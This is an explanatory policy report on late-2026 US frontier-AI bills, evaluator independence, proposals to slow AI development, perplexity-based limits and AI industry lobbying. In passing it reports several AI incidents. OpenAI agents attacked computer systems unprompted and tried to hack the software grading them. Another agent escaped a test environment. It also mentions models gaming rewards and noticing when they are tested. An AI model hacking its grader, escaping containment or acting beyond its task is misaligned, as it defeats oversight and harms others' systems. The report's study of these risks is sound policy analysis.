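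The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. It protects laws on children's safety, laws on how people use AI, and general laws that do not target AI developers. Although the clause refers to "new" duties, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the existing California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of what it is aimed at. The June draft would have overridden state rules on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date.

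The bill's preemption of state law has no delayed start, although many of the federal duties do. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. The largest companies would have a year to hire a licensed evaluator after Commerce licensed the first one. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. California might have to stop enforcing its own requirement for safety plans a year before the federal one began. Khan had warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint, and Congress could easily close it by starting preemption and the federal duties on the same date.

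### What Anthropic proposed in October

Anthropic's draft has many of the same provisions. Developers would have to publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators would periodically review the companies and their models, but would only have to register with Commerce, not obtain a license. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

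Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

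Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticized the draft for leaving the government unable to act against a model that might kill only a few people. This is accurate about the draft's power to block models, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same numerical thresholds for its emergency orders. The Act covers more kinds of danger than the draft, including chemical and nuclear weapons and models that commit theft or extortion without human oversight.

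Anthropic took the threshold from California law, which uses it to define the risks a company must plan for. A company can plan for a disaster years in advance, but under either bill, the government could stop a model only after showing that a disaster of that size was close. Officials could rarely show this until the model was already in use, and by then it might be too late.

### A worked example

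Suppose a company released a model two months ago, and an outside evaluator now finds prompts that make the model break into hospital and bank networks by itself. The evaluator estimates that one attack could cause $3 billion in damage, and expects criminals to discover the prompts soon. The company disagrees and leaves the model online.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has 72 hours after reaching its conclusion to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who can issue a provisional order the same day. If the order comes on day 3, the model goes offline that day. The company has until day 13 to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide by day 43. The order expires on day 48 unless the secretary makes it final, which would keep the model offline until day 138. The company cannot ask a judge to review the evidence until the order is final.

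Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also has 72 hours to report, but they are counted from when it completes its assessment. If it found the prompts in the first week of a two-month review, it might not have to report them for weeks, though a responsible evaluator would probably report them sooner. Commerce would then prepare a case for a judge. In an obvious emergency, the judge might act within a day or two, but could also ask for more evidence while the model stayed online.

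Under the blueprint OpenAI published in June, the evaluator would send its findings to CAISI, which could only recommend fixes. The company would make the decision, though victims could sue if an attack followed.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding | Commerce secretary | Commerce Department | CAISI |
| Deadline for reporting it | 72 hours after the evaluator's conclusion | 72 hours after the assessment ends | None given |
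| Who can stop the model | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Only the developer |
| Earliest stop | The same day | When the judge rules | When the developer chooses |
| When a court looks at the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days after the model goes offline | Before the model goes offline | Only if someone sues |

If the evaluator had estimated $600 million in damage, neither bill would let the government stop the model. The FRONTIER Act would still make the company respond in writing to the recommended fixes, and the evaluator would say whether the response was adequate.

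### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under either bill, the government could do little to stop a model unless an evaluator or someone else noticed the danger. The evaluator would often be the only outsider with full access, so its independence matters about as much as the government's power to block a model. Both bills let the developer choose its evaluator. Anthropic's draft also lets the developer pay the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets developers pay their yearly auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It doesn't specify who pays the licensed evaluators, but presumably the companies that hire them would.

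A ban on tying payment to the result helps only a little, because a company can hire another evaluator the next year. Licensing may help more. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, earns $10 million a year from each, and loses any client it fails. Failing one costs it $10 million a year, but passing a dangerous model could cost it its license, which is worth $50 million a year. It then has a financial reason to be honest if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that officials will catch it. An evaluator with one client has no such reason, since it loses the same $10 million a year whether it fails the client or loses its license.

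Since there are only about five frontier developers, several competing evaluators would mostly have one or two clients each. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring evaluators to prove their independence from the AI industry before they got a license. The under secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first, improving the chance of catching a lenient evaluator. An evaluator that had identified a problem and recommended an adequate fix would keep its license even if the company ignored the advice and the model later failed.

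But the bill removes another incentive for honesty by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Small organizations probably could not insure against a multibillion-dollar disaster, so few might apply for licenses without some protection. Illinois, by contrast, put penalties on evaluators.

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, has long argued for private oversight of this kind, and in 2025 he proposed that government authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can offer better pay than agencies and change their tests without waiting for new legislation. Fathom similarly favors competition because it expects competing evaluators to improve their methods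 faster than a statute could.

Ball has since moved toward mandatory oversight. In a New York Times essay with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, he wrote that Congress should require audits by "independent expert bodies overseen by the government." The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called this regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf. The charge that audits would keep out competitors applies poorly to the FRONTIER Act, since a company has to hire a licensed evaluator only if its revenue exceeds $5 billion.

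The stronger objection is that competition helps only if developers want strict evaluators, and they have little reason to. Anthropic's June framework suggested assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, and Khan mentioned rotating them. Any of these measures would weaken the tie between an evaluator and its client. Neither bill requires these measures, though the under secretary might be able to add some by regulation.

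### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collected this and other reactions. He thought Anthropic worried more that the government might enforce rules against it than that the government could not enforce them against everyone. He also objected to the timing, arguing that Republicans were about to lose the House and the next Congress would probably accept stricter rules, so a compromise in the autumn would be on worse terms.

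Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected most to the details of the blocking power. He said Commerce would have to show that no alternative to a suspension would prevent the disaster, and the court would not have to defer to Commerce's judgment. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model online. He thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does.

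Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping evaluators employed continuously and giving them better access to information. But it had almost no rulemaking and a much weaker emergency power, and he found it "kind of wild" that evaluators would not need a license. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

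Bullock also offered the best defense of the draft's weaker points, arguing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers and broad rulemaking more easily than anything else in the bill. Anthropic had seen this risk firsthand in the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June letter. The company therefore had a sincere reason to want a judge involved, and a commercial one, since it would lose sales whenever the government stopped one of its models.

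A judge's approval does not have to be slow, though. In June, Anthropic suggested that the government might impose temporary emergency restrictions, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. That would have stopped the model in the example as fast as the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would have reviewed the evidence much sooner, but Anthropic chose a weaker version for its draft bill.

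David Sacks, by contrast, objected that the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). This objection is odd if the draft kept the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June framework, which exempt most startups.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on October 18. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), quotes him at length. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law. He made these points about the criticisms:

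- **Blocking models.** He defended a "meaningful standard" for courts because the power is open to abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the power to urgent action on workplace or chemical hazards.
- **The threshold.** He said it came from California law and was probably due for review.
- **Recent incidents.** He noted that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require a report when a model escapes containment and gains access to outside systems.
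- **Evaluators.** Anthropic was working on requirements for them and on ways to prevent companies from shopping for lenient ones.

Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, while a frontier model could cause irreversible harm, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. He acknowledged that the power over internal use was a big improvement on earlier proposals, though the FRONTIER Act already had it. He also complained that the summer's incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, fell far below the threshold. He was right about the threshold for blocking, but the reporting rule that Cimino described would probably have covered the incident.

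Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This seems to conflict with the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies. Both could be true if an export license requirement does not count as a suspension. The June letter was formally such a requirement, so on that reading the draft would not have prevented the order that harmed Anthropic most that month, and officials could use the same method to avoid going to court.

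### The June promise on preemption

Anthropic's June framework accepted federal preemption of state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and only on the subjects those rules covered. The October draft overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, much as the FRONTIER Act does. Cimino pointed out that the draft keeps state laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability, and that it resolves unclear text in the states' favor.

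The draft fits the June text fairly well in the subjects it covers, with one large exception. Calvin read one provision as stopping states and their courts from suspending a model, even to protect residents from imminent catastrophe. This matters because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Cimino said Anthropic would clarify that states keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model and in setting standards for evaluators.

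The draft does worse on the condition that federal rules be strong. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, thought it was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He argued that by Anthropic's own June standard, it should not override state law at all. In June, Anthropic suggested that an agency could seek to block a company's new models if an evaluator had too little access or if the risk was "significant". The October draft would allow this only if a disaster was imminent. Bores seems right that Anthropic was asking states to give up as much as before in return for weaker federal rules, although Anthropic could say that the framework only listed options and never promised the strictest ones.

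### Where the bills stand

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Neither appears to have happened by early December, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. None of the 11 companion bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Anthropic's draft never had a sponsor, and iXBT reported that the company had still not presented a revised version as of October 22.

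Democrats will then control the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to become chair, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). A new version with Trahan's planned protection for stronger state laws would appeal less to Republicans, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

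Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were also working on a bill about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Semafor (2026) reported in September that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on its text, which the public had not seen. In the new Congress, party leaders first have to settle who will handle AI. Lau and colleagues reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on it, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority.

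## Proposals to slow frontier development

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a dangerous model, but neither would limit how fast companies build more capable ones. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed such limits in the autumn of 2026. Employees had already raised the subject in July, when more than 1,200 people working at frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it said that competition discouraged each company from doing so alone.

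### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this early form of recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

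Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

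1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, what companies do with new models internally.

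### The five principles

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese site, describes its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
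2. A government agency, or outsiders it approves, tests models and audits companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, officials can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
3. Companies give independent evaluators employee-like access.
4. After a big jump in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait.
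5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet safety and security standards for that level. Officials can stop the training or deployment of those that don't.

Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He wanted companies that obey federal law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

These principles are much stricter than Anthropic's October draft bill, under which only a judge could suspend a model and federal law would override several kinds of state rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the essay very good but pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested testing this by writing the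 bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

Amodei may have changed his mind, or the October draft may never have reflected his views. The elections in between also gave Anthropic less reason to defend a weak bill, because the next Congress was likely to want a stronger one.

### How much a waiting period would slow

During the wait, a company could still use its older models for research, so it would lose only the extra speed that the new model provides. If the new model makes research 50% faster than the previous one, the company would do work in a 75-day wait that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it would lose 25 days. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about 5 days.

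The wait would delay research more as models become more useful. If the new model made research ten times faster, a 75-day wait would set research back by more than 67 days. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would also limit the industry to about six generations a year, however fast the models worked. The rule would therefore have little effect now and a much larger one if AI research sped up dramatically, which is when Amodei thinks people would most need time to study a new model.

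Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that even these waits are too short. He said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The example supports his objection if each new model is only moderately better at research and the agency does not extend the waits.

A regulator would also need to know which work counts as improving the next model. Training it to write better code would presumably count, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might improve both its safety and its usefulness. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), by Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, addresses this problem for a different rule, a limit on the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. It recommends counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since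 companies will try to relabel what they do.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the rule for models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety and security research. It also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

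Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, noted that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But the same filing says the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

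Evaluators inside the company could check both promises, but the public might still learn little. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

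### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

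Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one did not. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could take away a company's license. His new proposal would restrict AI development itself much more than a license would, but it does not name anyone to enforce the limits.

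OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. For example, in a passage of four tokens, it might give the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%.

1. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.04.
2. The natural logarithm of 0.04 is about −3.22.
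3. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by four gives about 0.80, the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.

A lower score is better. If another model gave the second token 30% and was otherwise the same, its score would be about 0.76. Perplexity is e raised to this score. For the first model that is about 2.2, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

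Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He used the company's own code as the test text. The third column below converts each score into the average probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
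| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason step by step |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in perplexity have come with large new abilities that nobody could have predicted from the score. Pachocki therefore wants companies to stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to reading the reasoning that models write down.

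Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a page into 100 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 80 tokens and scores 1.0, they predict the page equally well, since both totals are 80. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test. Measuring uncertainty per byte of text would solve the token problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test.

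### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it measures only pretraining. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its score.

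ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reported the figures Kaplan used, which compare perplexity with an index of capabilities. The last column adds a hypothetical limit that would bar any model with a log-perplexity below 0.89.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index | Allowed under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
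| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the two stronger models. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the score. A company near the limit would want a worse score, and could perhaps get one by pretraining without the kinds of text that the test contains.

In Kaplan's view, a limit on pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining had misbehaved less, although they were also better at noticing when they were being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Kaplan also said companies could find better ways to train models while they waited to be allowed past a limit.

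These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one, and he had already acknowledged that the score misses gains made after pretraining. OpenAI also now writes a safety case, an argument that a step is safe, before major reinforcement learning runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Kaplan preferred a combination of capability tests, measures of how well models evade monitoring, evidence of AI speeding up research, embedded auditors and a delay before internal use. Anthropic already supported several of these. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how labs use their computing power. Perplexity is harder to dispute than most of these measures, so a law could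 use it as a warning sign that triggers closer testing.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is a problem for California's law and the FRONTIER Act too, because both use 10^26 as their threshold.

### Would limits protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting Amodei set the industry's pace when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic and OpenAI might well want the race to stop while they are ahead, but whether a limit would help them depends on its design.

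Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same speed. After a year, its position would depend on the rule:

| Rule | Challenger's position after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months behind |
| Everyone's progress halves | 12 months behind |
| Only the leader's progress halves | Level |
| Nobody may pass the leader's current level | Level after 6 months |

If a common speed limit halves the pace of AI development, a challenger needs twice as long to reach the leader's current capability, so the leader's advantage in time doubles. A ceiling on capability removes that advantage once challengers reach the ceiling. OpenAI has proposed a ceiling, and it and Anthropic would lose the most if the first limit were close to their current models. A limit far above those models would not affect them for now. OpenAI has not said where the limit should be.

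Amodei's waiting period is closer to a speed limit, but it would not slow everyone equally. It would most slow the company whose new models help its research most. Developers well behind the frontier would be exempt, so it would be a poor way to keep out newcomers. It could still protect Anthropic and OpenAI from a company just behind them, such as Google, especially if that company had found a way to improve faster.

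A reputation for caution could also help the companies attract customers and employees, as Amodei openly hopes, and fewer expensive training runs would save them money. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the second essay came out, though Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Can companies slow down by themselves?

Agreements among competitors to limit what they produce are usually illegal under US antitrust law, even when the companies have a good reason. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said companies could begin to reassure the public without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a law.

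Both views can be right, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. Publishing scores or letting in evaluators is fairly safe. Each company could also announce its own limit, and Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as something labs could adopt individually. A private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

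Competition is the other obstacle to slowing down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that every week a company waits, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to be the first to pause. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment. But 80,000 Hours reports that the company later released its Astra model even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe.

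Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little by itself, but not that it could do so for a year while its competitors caught up. Both companies also kept releasing more capable models that autumn. Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while Congress worked on a law, but he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

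### Competition with China

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six to seven months. If American progress slowed to half its pace for a year and China's did not, China would gain about six months and nearly close the gap. But the article argues that China would slow down too, because its developers save time by following American ones. For example, they train their models on the answers of American models and copy methods that others have shown to work. Without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

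One analyst estimates that limiting how companies develop AI would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The analyst also estimates that delaying only the release of models might preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Chinese researchers might find their own methods faster if they had to, but the estimates still weaken the claim that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China.

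Amodei also repeated Anthropic's call for tighter chip export controls and backed measures against copying from American models. Beijing dismissed his first essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the essay's proposals would exclude China through "regulatory monopolies".

### A ban, or no slowdown

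Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared AI companies to drivers speeding toward a cliff and said they should "hit the brakes".

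Under a ban, nobody would have to judge each new model, which Westover and Sheffield think regulators do not know how to do reliably. They warned that under Amodei's approach, companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". But Congress would have to define the level of intelligence at which the ban applies. Models already outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and still make mistakes that few people would make, so the ban, like OpenAI's limits, would need a good measure of intelligence. The ban would also presumably lower the value of the AI shares that Sanders wants to give the public.

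In his essay, Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do so, or say whether he would support a pause that included China.

President Trump opposed even Amodei's version in September. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy. Later that month he signed the White House Accord, which commits companies only to controls and audits, not to a slower pace. David Sacks suggested relying on product liability. Lawsuits would work best for harm that a company can pay for, and much less well for the losses Amodei described, which could exceed the company's value.

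In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan warned that a slowdown could delay new cures and other benefits. They recommended that the government prepare the tools for a slowdown now and use them only if the risks turn out to be serious.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose limits, since companies that train fewer large models may buy fewer chips. In July it signed the letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed the Accord. When Huang testified before Congress late in the year, he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

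## Research on company influence over AI policy

AI companies also lobby officials in private and pay for political campaigns. Federal law requires them to report much of this spending, so its size is fairly well known. The effect of the spending is much harder to determine. Academic studies of the industry's influence have mostly counted the methods companies use, and only a few look at whether policy changed as a result.

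### Lobbying

The table shows what six companies spent on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington in First Half* (2026).

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
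| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The six companies paid 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

Companies newer to lobbying increased their spending again between July and September. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest ever, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. The watchdog group POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent 61% more than a year earlier. That growth rate is approximate, because POGO's total for the three was $7.5 million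 and the companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million.

Each company reports its total lobbying spending per quarter and a list of subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money went to AI. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, trade and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Another measure is lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related work, which was almost $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

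The subjects the companies lobby on are often close to what they ask for in public. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on a bill to make data center developers pay for their electricity.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that companies lobby as much for government support as against regulation (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)). Her description is more accurate than that of Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Steinhauser exaggerated, since Anthropic has asked for binding rules.

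These sums are tiny compared with what the companies could gain. OpenAI's proposed tax credit could have been worth up to $140 billion to Stargate's investors, and OpenAI's spending in its record quarter was about 0.001% of that. OpenAI does not appear to have received the credit. A company's spending, whether modest or heavy, therefore doesn't show how much influence it has.

### Campaign spending

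Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. Two rival networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterms.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants a single national approach to AI regulation. It started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It copied the strategy of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's ads cover subjects such as immigration and jobs, and that some never mention AI.

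Public First backs candidates who want stricter oversight. One of its groups, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)). Some of its other donors are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that they are independent of these groups, though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future (Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)). Meta has its own committees and planned to put $65 million into state elections.

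NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the midterm results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate probably reflects its choice of candidates, because many of them were in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other 8 had even odds, about 42 would win without any help. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

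Leading the Future's costliest failure in the general election was probably in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million supporting her (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so she might have lost by more without the money.

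Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the networks largely stayed out of general elections.

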